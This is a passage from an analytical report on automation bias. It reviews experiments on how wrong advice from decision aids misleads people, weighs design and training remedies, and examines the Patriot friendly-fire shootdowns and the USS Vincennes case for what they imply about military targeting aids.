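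In the first experiment, 14 engineering students worked alone and 42 had an aid that diagnosed each fault. The researchers had warned the 42 that the aid wasn't perfect and they should check its diagnoses. After 18 correct diagnoses in a row, the aid gave a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 students (43 percent) accepted it. Of the 14 working alone, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading that was needed to show it was wrong. These 11 spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas students who caught the error spent much longer. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the 11 had looked at the readings without taking them in.

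They tested this idea in a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student responded to a wrong diagnosis and asked what the readings had been. Of the 11 students who accepted the diagnosis, six hadn't opened all the necessary readings, four had opened them but couldn't correctly report what they showed, and one knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis but accepted it anyway. Of the 77 who rejected it, only four couldn't recall everything they had checked.

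These are small numbers, and the proportions vary between studies. In earlier experiments by Bahner and colleagues with the same kind of task, between 21 and 75 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of those who did hadn't checked it properly. Still, a record that an operator opened the relevant image or sensor reading is weak evidence that they considered it.

The three aids in the first experiment also differed in what they did after the diagnosis. One did nothing more, another recommended repairs, and the third carried them out. Between 36 and 50 percent of each group accepted the wrong diagnosis, with no significant difference between groups. Even the simplest aid gave its users a diagnosis, whereas users of the battlefield list had to work out the answer from the distances. This may explain why information did less harm than recommendations in the battlefield study,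 at 80 percent reliability, but the simplest aid had no clear advantage here.

### Remembering evidence that wasn't there

Three of the four students who misreported the readings said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied. It had actually been much lower.

Professional pilots have made similar mistakes. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias* (1998), had pilots fly a simulator in which a message falsely warned of an engine fire, with no other sign of one. Every pilot shut the engine down. Afterwards, 67 percent recalled at least one confirming sign that hadn't been there, according to the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that the pilots said the message alone wasn't enough to establish a fire.

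It isn't clear whether the false memories caused the shutdowns. A pilot might have misread an instrument and acted on the misreading, or might have acted on the message alone and later falsely remembered the evidence a careful pilot would have wanted. The students' errors are slightly better evidence of misperception, because the students had spent so little time on the readings and were questioned immediately. Either way, if an investigator asks an officer why they approved a strike, the officer may sincerely describe confirming evidence that never existed.

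### Giving the evidence too little weight

Skitka ran three questionnaire studies, in which participants didn't have to look for any information, to find out whether people prefer a computer's advice to other evidence. In one, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft with two engines. A computer indicated that the first engine was on fire, while the gauges indicated that the second was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the problem, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges.

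Participants showed no overall preference for the computer and mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Two further studies, with 130 students in total, involved a car and a nuclear reactor and found no such preference either. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they don't check other sources, not because they check them and then discount them.

This conclusion fits the second life-support experiment, where only one error in 11 came from knowingly overriding the evidence. But both kinds of study made the evidence unusually clear. The questionnaires gave reliability as a percentage, and the life-support readings contradicted the wrong diagnosis. Advice can influence how someone interprets a blurred image of a vehicle much more easily.

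The car and reactor studies found a preference for acting over doing nothing. Students chose to shut down the reactor about 68 percent of the time, whether the computer or the gauges indicated a problem. In the car study, they leaned towards stopping in a safe neighbourhood but not in a dangerous one. People might therefore be somewhat more inclined to follow a recommendation to attack because it is a recommendation to act, though the obvious danger of attacking the wrong people could cancel this effect. In the drone experiments, advice dissuaded people from attacking more easily than it persuaded them to attack.

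### How advice tips an uncertain decision

Evidence-accumulation models describe how advice can change a decision even when someone is looking at the evidence. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026) explain a common version in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*. Each possible answer has its own running total of evidence, which rises at its own speed, and the person chooses the answer whose total reaches a threshold first. The starting points and speeds vary randomly from one decision to the next, so the person sometimes chooses the wrong answer. Higher thresholds make decisions slower but more accurate.

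In such a model, advice can make the total for the recommended answer rise faster, make the total for the other answer rise more slowly, or change the thresholds. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the threshold is 100 units and, without advice, the total for the correct answer rises by 25 units a second and the total for the wrong answer by 15. The table shows what happens if wrong advice changes one of these speeds by 12 units a second.

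| | Correct answer reaches threshold | Wrong answer reaches threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 4.0 seconds | 6.7 seconds | Correct, after 4.0 seconds |
| Wrong advice speeds up the recommended answer | 4.0 seconds | 3.7 seconds | Wrong, after 3.7 seconds |
| Wrong advice slows the other answer | 7.7 seconds | 6.7 seconds | Wrong, after 6.7 seconds |

The two mechanisms produce the same error at different speeds, so researchers can use response times to tell them apart. Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues did this in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (2021), using a simulated air traffic control task. Twenty-four people each made 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft would pass too close to each other, half of them with an aid that was right 90 percent of the time. They had up to eight seconds for each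 decision.

Correct advice raised accuracy from 89 to 94 percent. With wrong advice, accuracy was 73 percent, a loss of about 16 points if people would also have scored 89 percent alone on those decisions. The model fitted the results best when advice mainly slowed the build-up of evidence for the answer it contradicted. On this account, wrong advice lowered accuracy by slowing the correct answer, but people didn't simply accept the advice, because they still needed evidence from the display to reach the threshold for choosing the wrong one.

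Wrong advice made the participants less accurate even though they seem to have relied on the aid too little for the best average accuracy. By the signal-detection benchmark, an ideal user who was 89 percent accurate alone would score about 98 percent with correct advice from this aid and 63 percent with wrong advice. The participants gained less from correct advice and lost less from wrong advice. They had good reason to be careful, because the payment formula penalised accepting wrong advice nine times as heavily as rejecting correct advice.

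Researchers using the model infer from people's answers and response times how fast evidence for each answer builds up. If it builds up slowly, they can't tell from the model alone whether people gave the evidence less weight or spent less time looking at it. The model can help them test whether advice triggers a decision directly, but they still need a record of what people checked.

The effect may not be specific to machines. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (2025), participants accumulated evidence for accepting or rejecting advice at the same speed whether it came from an AI or a person.

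### Why correct advice makes the next error more harmful

In the battlefield experiment, each wrong recommendation did more harm when the aid was usually right. Manzey and colleagues explain this kind of result with two feedback loops. Each time an aid is right, people trust it a little more and check it a little less. If nothing goes wrong, they have saved effort, which reinforces checking less. When they see the aid fail, they trust it less and check it more, and this second loop is much stronger than the first.

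A reliable aid gives people long runs of correct advice and few failures to learn from. If errors occur at random, the chance that the ten recommendations before an error were all correct is less than 1 percent for an aid that is right 60 percent of the time, 11 percent for one that is right 80 percent of the time, and 90 percent for one that is right 99 percent of the time. An error from a more reliable aid is therefore more likely to reach someone who has had no recent reason to check its advice.

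The second life-support experiment supports part of this explanation. Some students saw the aid fail at the start of the session, and others saw no failure until the end. While the aid was working correctly, students who had seen the early failure opened 97 percent of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92 percent. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of the 44 students who had already seen a failure accepted it, compared with 9 of the 44 who hadn't.

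The number of correct diagnoses before the failure mattered less than the theory predicts. Among students with no earlier failure, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 after twenty. That difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that longer runs made students more careless. Students who had seen the aid fail slowly regained trust in it as it kept giving correct diagnoses, but they went on checking almost everything.

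People in the battlefield experiment saw the aid fail at both levels of reliability, so not having seen a failure yet can't fully explain the difference between the levels. How often they saw failures presumably mattered too. *Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2022), which reports another air traffic control experiment, suggests how. When the aid was right 75 percent of the time, people mostly treated it as an adviser whose advice changed how they used their own evidence. When it was right 95 percent of the time, they treated the advice itself as evidence for the recommended answer, which could push them directly towards a decision. Wrong advice from the more reliable aid also affected their choices more.

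People need to know which aid they are using for this to happen. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, reliability had less influence when the researchers randomly mixed aids of different reliability than when people used each aid in a separate block. An officer who works with a single system for months would have time to form expectations about it.

### Do people have to be busy?

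Researchers long thought that people over-rely on automation mainly when they are doing several things at once. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people often overlooked an automated system's failures when they also had manual tasks, but not when monitoring the system was their only job. Competing tasks give people a reason to look elsewhere, and a reliable aid makes that seem safe. Time pressure can have a similar effect. In accumulation models, people gather evidence until it reaches a threshold. When they need to answer quickly, they lower the threshold and decide on less evidence, which leaves them less chance to overcome a bad recommendation.

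In a 2017 review, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera argued that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, and that the difficulty of checking the aid may matter more than the number of tasks. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) gives some support to the first claim. People prescribing medicines missed errors when the software gave no alert and acted on alerts that were wrong, but interruptions didn't change how often they made either mistake. The complexity of the prescribing task had no effect either, which the researchers hadn't expected.

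The radiologists who rated mammograms with simulated AI suggestions had no other task either, and they were still much less accurate when a suggestion was wrong than when it was right.

The life-support experiments provide evidence that people skip more checks when checking is difficult. Students opened 98 percent of the necessary readings when two were enough to verify a diagnosis, but completed only 91 percent of the necessary steps for the most complex faults, which also required them to adjust the system and see how it responded. Students whose aid carried out the repairs were the most likely to skip these adjustments. But everyone in these experiments had two side tasks, so the results can't show how people would have behaved with only one.

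People therefore probably don't have to be busy to show automation bias, though being busy may well make it worse. An officer with no other duties could still follow a wrong recommendation if checking it meant requesting new imagery or comparing several intelligence reports.

### Is it reasonable not to check?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that researchers were too quick to call people complacent. Someone with several displays to watch can't look at all of them continuously, and should look least often at the one that rarely fails. Even a person who divided their attention perfectly would miss some failures. Researchers can therefore attribute a missed failure to complacency only if the person checked less often than they should have, and judging that requires a standard for how often to check.

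A simple calculation shows how such a standard would depend on reliability. If a check catches a share p of wrong recommendations, a wrong decision costs L, and each check costs c, checking is worthwhile when:

(1 − r)pL > c

Suppose a check catches nine in ten wrong recommendations, and a wrong decision is as bad as having to make 20 checks. Checking is then worthwhile if the aid is right less than about 94 percent of the time. If the aid is right 99 percent of the time, it is sensible never to check, even though every wrong recommendation would then get through. A larger loss on each rare error can therefore result from sensible behaviour. Strickland and colleagues also point out that it can be optimal for people to always follow an aid that is more accurate than they are, even though researchers would label the resulting errors misuse.

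A reliable aid is still worth checking if its errors do enough harm. If a wrongful attack is as bad as the effort of 10,000 checks, checking is worthwhile even when the aid is right 99.9 percent of the time. The operator does the work of checking, but people in the target area may suffer from a mistake, so a rate of checking that suits a busy operator could be far too low.

The NASA report gives the objection some support. Students with the computer did better than students working alone, and scored almost exactly as they would have by always relying on it. But checking the gauges would have taken little effort and improved their scores further, because they knew the gauges were always right.

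Manzey and colleagues did use a standard, which Bahner and colleagues had developed in response to the same problem. They identified the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, then measured the share of those readings that participants opened. The standard is based on the assumption that every diagnosis deserves a full check, which was reasonable because the researchers had told participants to check. It doesn't establish how much checking would be worthwhile for someone with other demands on their time.

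Moray and Inagaki's argument could excuse the seven students in the first experiment who left some readings unopened. It is much harder to apply to the 11 who opened all the necessary readings, because they had already taken the time a check requires and still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

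## Which changes to the aid or its users reduce the loss?

Some people follow wrong advice without checking it, and others check it but don't take in what they see. Designers can change what the aid displays, and armed forces can change how they train people and divide the work. The ideal remedy would raise people's accuracy when the advice is wrong (W) without lowering their accuracy when it is correct (C). Making people suspicious of everything the aid produces is easier, but if the aid is 95 percent reliable, each percentage point lost on C cancels a gain of 19 points on W.

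### Information in place of a recommendation

After the battlefield experiment, Rovira and colleagues advised designers to offer information when they can't guarantee reliable recommendations. Sarter and Schroeder had already compared the two kinds of aid in a flight simulator, in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001). Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that identified the icing problem, and nine had a command display that showed them how to respond.

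Pilots stalled in 30.00 percent of cases without an aid, 18.08 percent with correct advice and 88.89 percent with wrong advice. If avoiding a stall counts as a correct decision, accuracy was 70 percent unaided (U), 82 percent with correct advice (C) and 11 percent with wrong advice (W). Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by 59 points, about three times the loss in the battlefield experiment. By the break-even formula, the aid would have to be right about 83 percent of the time for pilots to stall no more often than they did without it.

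Wrong advice did somewhat more harm when it came from the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. But pilots with the status display must also have stalled in at least about 78 percent of cases when the advice was wrong. The figure of 88.89 percent combines two equal-sized groups, so the status display's rate would be about 78 percent even if pilots with the command display had stalled every time.

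In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested 30 instructor pilots with a similar aid and did not reproduce the difference between display types. The icing studies are therefore weak evidence for showing users information instead of recommendations.

Information can also appear harmless because people ignore it, in which case there is no reason to provide it. The Australian trainee officers who saw labels on video clips did about equally well with right labels, wrong labels and no labels. Dobos and colleagues point out that people may not always consider an aid's output at all, though most researchers assume they do.

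A 2014 meta-analysis covered 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree means that the system does more of the work or takes over a later stage of it. The researchers ranked the versions in each experiment by degree of automation and calculated how closely that ranking matched people's performance, on a scale from −1 to +1. Higher degrees were associated with better performance while the automation worked (+0.51, from 16 experiments) and worse performance after it failed (−0.34, from nine).

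Both relationships were stronger in six experiments that compared a system that only analysed information with one that also selected or carried out actions, with correlations of +0.68 and −0.90. The researchers concluded that the critical boundary is between analysing information and selecting an action, and that people should keep some part in choosing the action if a failure would be serious.

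In this analysis, however, "failure" means that the automation stopped and people had to do the task by hand, as if the window beside the battlefield map went blank after an hour of use. The operator would then know that they had to work out the pairing themselves, but a wrong recommendation comes with no such warning. Someone out of practice could do badly when the window goes blank, yet still be good at spotting wrong recommendations.

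The researchers counted errors caused by wrong advice separately, as loss of situation awareness (no longer knowing what is going on). The correlation for this loss was weaker, at −0.29. Five of the 11 experiments found a loss with more automation, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

The −0.90 also appears to come from only two of the six experiments, both from the laboratory that ran the life-support studies. The six include the 2007 battlefield experiment, the 1990 air-defence experiment and Sarter and Schroeder's study, so the meta-analysis doesn't independently support those three. The boundary is plausible, but how much it matters when the advice is wrong is less certain than the meta-analysis might suggest. Designers who limit an aid to information also give up some of the benefit of correct recommendations, as the +0.68 implies.

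### Showing how confident the aid is

People can't tell from an aid's overall reliability which of its recommendations to doubt. McGuirl and Sarter therefore gave 15 pilots a continually updated display of the aid's confidence, while another 15 knew only its overall reliability. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a simulator that moved like an aircraft.

Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. But *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports that many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was correct. The display therefore raised W but lowered C for the low-confidence advice.

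That strategy worked because the researchers had set the aid's advice to be correct 89 percent of the time when it showed high confidence and 25 percent of the time when it showed low confidence. A pilot who rejected 100 low-confidence recommendations would have rejected 75 wrong ones and 25 right ones. If the low-confidence advice had been right 60 percent of the time, the same pilot would have rejected 40 wrong ones and 60 right ones.

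*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested the second case with 131 students. They had up to 25 seconds to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. An aid recommended one and was right 75 percent of the time. For about half of the students, each recommendation was also labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which the researchers explained meant 90 or 60 percent.

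The confidence labels had no overall effect on accuracy, speed or workload, although students did notice them. The labels changed how willing students were to agree with the aid, but didn't make them better at telling right advice from wrong. When the label showed high confidence, students were right 91 percent of the time after correct advice and 64 percent after wrong advice. When it showed only some confidence, the figures were 87 and 74 percent. Students also took nearly two seconds longer over the recommendations labelled less confident.

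The labels could have helped a little. Students were about 83 percent accurate in practice without the aid. If they had accepted all the highly confident advice and relied on themselves for the rest, they would have scored about 86.5 percent.

Bartlett and McCarley found that people who classified patterns of dots gained nothing from seeing how certain the aid was. But graded alarms, which can show "potentially too high" as well as "ok" and "too high", improved performance in experiments where people also had a second task. People with little time to check the aid's advice may depend more on signs of its certainty.

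The fall in W on confident errors is a concern for a targeting aid because a good decoy might well produce a wrong recommendation with a high confidence score. The high score would discourage the operator from questioning the recommendation.

### Showing what the recommendation depends on

In *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation* (2014), Rovira and colleagues showed people the state of the factors that affected the aid's reliability. Unlike a confidence score, such a display can show people why they should doubt the advice. For example, if a recommended route depended on a weather report, it might show that the report was six hours old.

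Seventeen participants had to give surveillance assets new tasks at short notice and replan their routes. They worked by hand, with a recommendation aid that was right 80 percent of the time, or with the same aid plus contextual information. Correct recommendations significantly improved surveillance coverage compared with working by hand. Wrong recommendations hurt performance, but the contextual information offset some of the loss.

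This result is promising because the display improved performance when the aid failed. But the sample was small, and the contextual information removed only part of the loss. Rovira and colleagues also measured speed but report no change in it in their abstract. The task was to choose where to look, so a poor choice wasted surveillance time and didn't put anyone under attack.

The remedy works only if the designers know which factors make the aid unreliable and can measure them. This is fairly easy when the factor is an old weather report or a blurred image, but much harder when a machine-learning system has picked up a misleading pattern that nobody has noticed.

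### Explaining the aid's reasoning

The vehicle experiment also tested explanations. For each mission, the better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it, with different weights for each. Conditions along the route, such as rain, changed the scores. In half the missions, students saw only the recommendation and how much weight the aid gave to each factor. In the other half, they also saw bar graphs of how the aid had calculated each score.

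Students could find the aid's mistakes by comparing the graphs with the map. If the aid had left out rain on a vehicle's route, the graph had no rain symbol, and if it had miscalculated the effect, the graph showed the wrong number.

The table combines the groups with and without confidence labels. The overall figures are calculated from the published rates.

| | Correct advice (C) | Wrong advice (W) | All decisions | Time for a correct decision |
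|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice without the aid | – | – | 83% (U) | 14.2 seconds |
| Aid without graphs | 86% | 72% | 82.5% | 11.7 seconds |
| Aid with graphs | 91% | 73% | 86.5% | 10.7 seconds |

The graphs helped people accept good advice and decide faster, but they hardly changed how often people caught bad advice. Wrong recommendations still lowered accuracy by about 10 points compared with practice.

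Even so, the graphs probably made the difference between an aid that didn't improve accuracy and one that did. By the break-even formula, the aid without graphs had to be right about 79 percent of the time to match unaided accuracy, but it was right only 75 percent of the time. With graphs, it had to be right only about 56 percent of the time. These estimates are rough because the unaided figure comes from 20 practice missions at the start. If students would have reached 87 percent accuracy alone with more practice, neither version of the aid improved their accuracy.

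*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments with this kind of task, two of them new. Explanations raised C, sped up decisions, reduced workload, increased trust and made people more inclined to agree with the aid. They did not significantly change W.

Signal detection theory helps to explain this combination. Explanations seem to have made people better at telling good advice from bad, which should raise both C and W, but also more willing to agree with advice, which should raise C and lower W. The two effects add up for C and roughly cancel out for W.

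The balance varies between experiments. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff and colleagues found that fuller explanations raised C from 88 to 94 percent, again with no significant effect on W. With less detailed explanations, people rejected more good advice from the less reliable aid than from the more reliable one. Fuller explanations removed that difference, but people still caught fewer errors when the aid was more reliable. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, explanations lowered W and left people less able to tell good advice from bad.

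Suppose a targeting aid has these properties, and all its errors are recommendations to attack people who aren't legitimate targets. Explanations would then lead officers to approve more of the justified attacks, and sooner, but they would stop about the same share of wrongful attacks.

Tatasciore and colleagues ran two new experiments to test whether people would use explanations better if they had asked for them. The 161 students could choose on each mission whether to see the graphs. They chose to see them on only about 41 percent of missions, and 33 students never did. They asked more often when a mission looked difficult, but having the choice didn't improve accuracy compared with always or never showing the graphs. It also increased their workload in the first experiment.

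Explanations may also help least when people are under pressure. Tatasciore and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, explanations didn't offset the harm done by high time pressure or by other tasks. People need practice too, since in the second of the new experiments the graphs had no clear benefit in the first block of missions but a significant one in the last. But more realistic studies with experts, including soldiers and nuclear plant operators, have generally found that explanations improve performance.

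### Explanations in Israeli targeting decisions

The experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel come much closer to real targeting. More detailed information closed the gap in approvals that Shereshevsky reports. *Black Box Warfare* concludes that such "explainable AI" features also promoted more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations.

According to a reader's comment under Schneier's blog post on the study, the second experiment added only three points of source data to the strike scenarios. If the first experiment had none, the estimate of the explanations' effect depends partly on comparing the two experiments, whose participants may have differed in other ways.

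The bigger problem is that the researchers measured willingness to approve a strike. An explanation raises C if it makes officers more willing to approve justified strikes, and lowers W if it makes them more willing to approve unjustified ones. Either effect would narrow the gap in approval between AI and human intelligence. In the vehicle experiments, where each mission had a correct answer, explanations made people more inclined to agree with the aid in general, and the same tendency could have produced the Israeli result.

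It is also possible that the officers judged the evidence better. To find out, researchers would need to include strikes that should be refused, such as ones where the source data contradicts the recommendation, and count how many of these the officers refuse with and without the explanation. This test would be especially valuable because the participants were military personnel and the interface imitated a real system.

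### Letting people see the aid fail

The first life-support experiment showed that warning people that an aid makes mistakes isn't enough. Seeing the aid fail seems to work better. In the second life-support experiment, W was about 80 percent among students who had not yet seen the aid fail and 95 percent among those who had. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty, so the result needs repeating. But it is consistent with an earlier experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in which people who experienced failures during training later checked more of the information behind an aid's diagnoses.

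The extra checking takes time, which matters more in air defence than in planning a strike for the next day. It could also make people reject good advice. If the aid is right 95 percent of the time, a drop of less than one point in C would cancel a gain of that size in W, so the case for such training depends mainly on how much harm the remaining errors do.

Trainers also have to choose which failures to show. Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. People who learn to question a recommendation may still fail to search for a target the aid hasn't flagged. An exercise can also include only the failures its designers have thought of, but an enemy will try to cause new ones.

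There is little evidence on whether general education about AI has the same effect. The West Point comparison is inconclusive because the cadets were better at identifying aircraft than the public. A direct test would train one group of officers with an aid that fails in realistic ways, give another group the same amount of practice with an aid that never fails, and compare both C and W on new problems.

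### Making people answerable for accuracy

In another experiment with the simple flight simulator, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when told they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Because the computer's failures caused these errors, accountability raised W.

Accountability for some parts of the task, such as responding quickly, didn't bring the same benefit as accountability for others. This makes sense, because someone who expects criticism for being slow has a reason to skip a check. An armed force that judges its officers by how many targets they process could easily increase automation bias.

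In the 1998 study of professional pilots by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots they were accountable had no significant effect. Pilots already answer for the safety of a flight, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and careful pilots may both check more and feel more responsible.

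Raising the stakes has had inconsistent effects. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment with a similar vehicle task in which people checked the advice more and caught more errors when mistakes cost them more of their bonus. They used the same method in the first of their own experiments and found no effect on accuracy or on how often people asked for explanations. Losing part of a bonus is a very weak substitute for the consequences of a wrongful attack, so these results are little guide to how officers would respond.

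Accountability may also lead officers to protect themselves from blame. An officer who expects more blame for overruling the software than for following it is safest accepting its advice, while one who expects more blame for following it is safest rejecting the advice, even when it is right. Officers have a reason to examine the evidence before accepting or rejecting the advice only if they are held accountable for whether the decision was correct.

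### Adding a second person

Adding a second person could reduce the number of missed events. In Skitka's original flight experiment, people using the computer missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce. Two such people monitoring the instruments independently would both miss the same event about 17 percent of the time.

In practice, adding a second person did not measurably raise W. The 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey covers studies of both students and professional pilots that compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were about as likely as the individuals to miss events that the computer didn't announce and to follow its wrong instructions.

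The calculation is valid only if the two people's errors are independent, but they were watching the same computer, so a missing or wrong instruction could mislead both. Each may also have checked less because the other was there. Two officers reviewing the same recommendation on one screen would face both problems. An officer who identified the target from the original images before seeing the recommendation would be a more independent check, though the decision would take longer.

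## What do weapons used in combat show?

Combat records can't directly show whether an aid made decisions worse, because they lack a comparable set of decisions made without it. They also include few of the correct decisions, because an army investigates when it shoots down a friendly aircraft but seldom when a crew rightly holds its fire.

This makes it almost impossible to calculate accuracy from the public record. Suppose an aid gives 50 wrong recommendations during a war and crews reject 48 of them. Wrong-advice accuracy (W) is 96 percent. If the aid gives only two wrong recommendations and crews accept both, W is zero. In both cases, the public hears only about two disasters.

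Inquiries can still establish what an aid displayed, what else people knew, how long they had and what they did.

### The British Tornado

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's radar display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the soldiers. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, got no reply, and fired.

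Several of the eight contributory factors listed by the inquiry made the wrong label harder to catch. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers knew little about other traffic in the area. They had not loaded the codes for one type of identification signal, and the Tornado's equipment for answering another type was faulty. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

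The missing reply was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the computer had already used it, along with the flight path, to classify the Tornado as a missile. Anyone who took the missing reply as confirmation of that classification would have counted it twice, though the inquiry doesn't say whether the soldiers did.

Without the label, they would probably have held their fire. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, notes that Patriot had no general air-defence role in this war. It could fire only at ballistic missiles or, in self-defence, at anti-radiation missiles, so the label was the reason to shoot. This is about as close as a combat case comes to showing that wrong advice made a decision worse than it would have been without the advice.

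US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The soldiers did what the army had taught them, so blaming the error on their gullibility would be misleading.

Mary Cummings, who ran the Tomahawk experiment, has written that Patriot operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, but the British figure for the Tornado is about a minute. The two figures may measure different things, such as a general limit on vetoes and the total time available in one engagement. Even so, the ten-second figure shouldn't be used to explain this shootdown. The soldiers had more time than participants in the battlefield experiments, but much less evidence to check the label against.

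Whether the crew or the system fired is less clear, because Patriot can engage with or without an operator. According to the British account, the crew launched the missile, but the Defense Science Board describes the operating procedure in the war as "largely automatic". In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator stops it. If it was in that mode, the soldiers failed to veto the system's decision.

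### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". This precaution contributed to a second shootdown, according to Hawley (2017) in *Patriot Wars*. Hawley, a psychologist, led the US Army's work on operator vigilance after the two incidents.

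On 2 April 2003, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. Two batteries reported an incoming missile to their command centre, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the nonexistent target, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

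The laboratory experiments don't cover this kind of failure. The officer gave an order without realising that it would make the system shoot, rather than accepting a recommendation to shoot. An officer who was better at judging advice might have doubted the missile track, but still wouldn't have known what the order would do. The two batteries' agreement may also have been weak evidence of a missile, since the same interference could have misled both.

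Investigators and Hawley disagree about how much the soldiers were to blame. Central Command's inquiry found that they had violated launch procedures, but its published summary gave no details. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). Hawley says the crews in both incidents did what they had been trained to do. An army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, a judgment Hawley considers hindsight. The Defense Science Board, whose full report is classified, warns that there was often too little data to establish exactly why such incidents happened.

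### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

In 30 days of war, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board counts eight of these as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The batteries also engaged the two friendly aircraft, so nine of their 11 engagements (82 percent) were against real missiles.

The coalition also flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down one aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. By that measure, the system and its crews were right more than 99.99 percent of the time. The 82 percent figure is more useful to an officer about to fire, because it measures how often firing was right. It doesn't measure the aid's reliability, which also depends on how many false tracks crews ignored, and nobody has published that number.

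Whether nine to two is an acceptable ratio depends on what the missiles would have hit. A missile that reached a crowded base could have killed far more people than the three who died in the two aircraft. Hawley says that ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complex for direct human control, so people working alone would probably have stopped few or none of the nine. Patriot may therefore have done more good than harm, even though it caused two fatal decisions that people would probably not have made without it.

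That doesn't excuse the way the army used it. The British inquiry thought the rule for recognising anti-radiation missiles should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq actually had. A narrower rule might have spared the Tornado without affecting defence against ballistic missiles.

Hawley traces the problem to 1991, when Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles made the army complacent. The army then trained operators less and staffed crews with less experienced people. In laboratory studies, people who have repeatedly seen an aid succeed tend to check it less. The army as a whole seems to have done something similar, and it left its operators less able, as well as less motivated, to check the system.

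The army later changed the training to include incidents like those of 2003 and taught operators to question the system's classifications. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without specific permission. Hawley points out that permission would often come too late to stop a ballistic missile. No more missiles arrived, so the war gave no evidence of how much this restriction weakened protection.

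### USS Vincennes

In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites this as an example of algorithm aversion, stating that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. If so, the crew made the opposite mistake from the one in the Tornado case.

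The US military's investigation supports a weaker version of the claim. Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code, but members of the crew reported that it was descending and had sent a military code. Aegis had the right information, but it did not give the captain a verdict of "airliner" for the crew to overrule. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably distorted how the crew understood the data.

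The crew erred much like the students who opened the right readings and misreported them, except that no wrong recommendation had misled the crew. Their error shows that people can make a catastrophic identification mistake even when the machine has good data, so unaided human judgement is not a safe baseline. But it is poor evidence that people distrust algorithms, because the crew seem to have believed their reports came from the system.

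In the Patriot and Vincennes cases, crews made errors both by trusting an aid that was wrong and by disregarding one that was right. The cases can't show which error is more common, because investigators looked into them only after people had died.

### What Maven recommends

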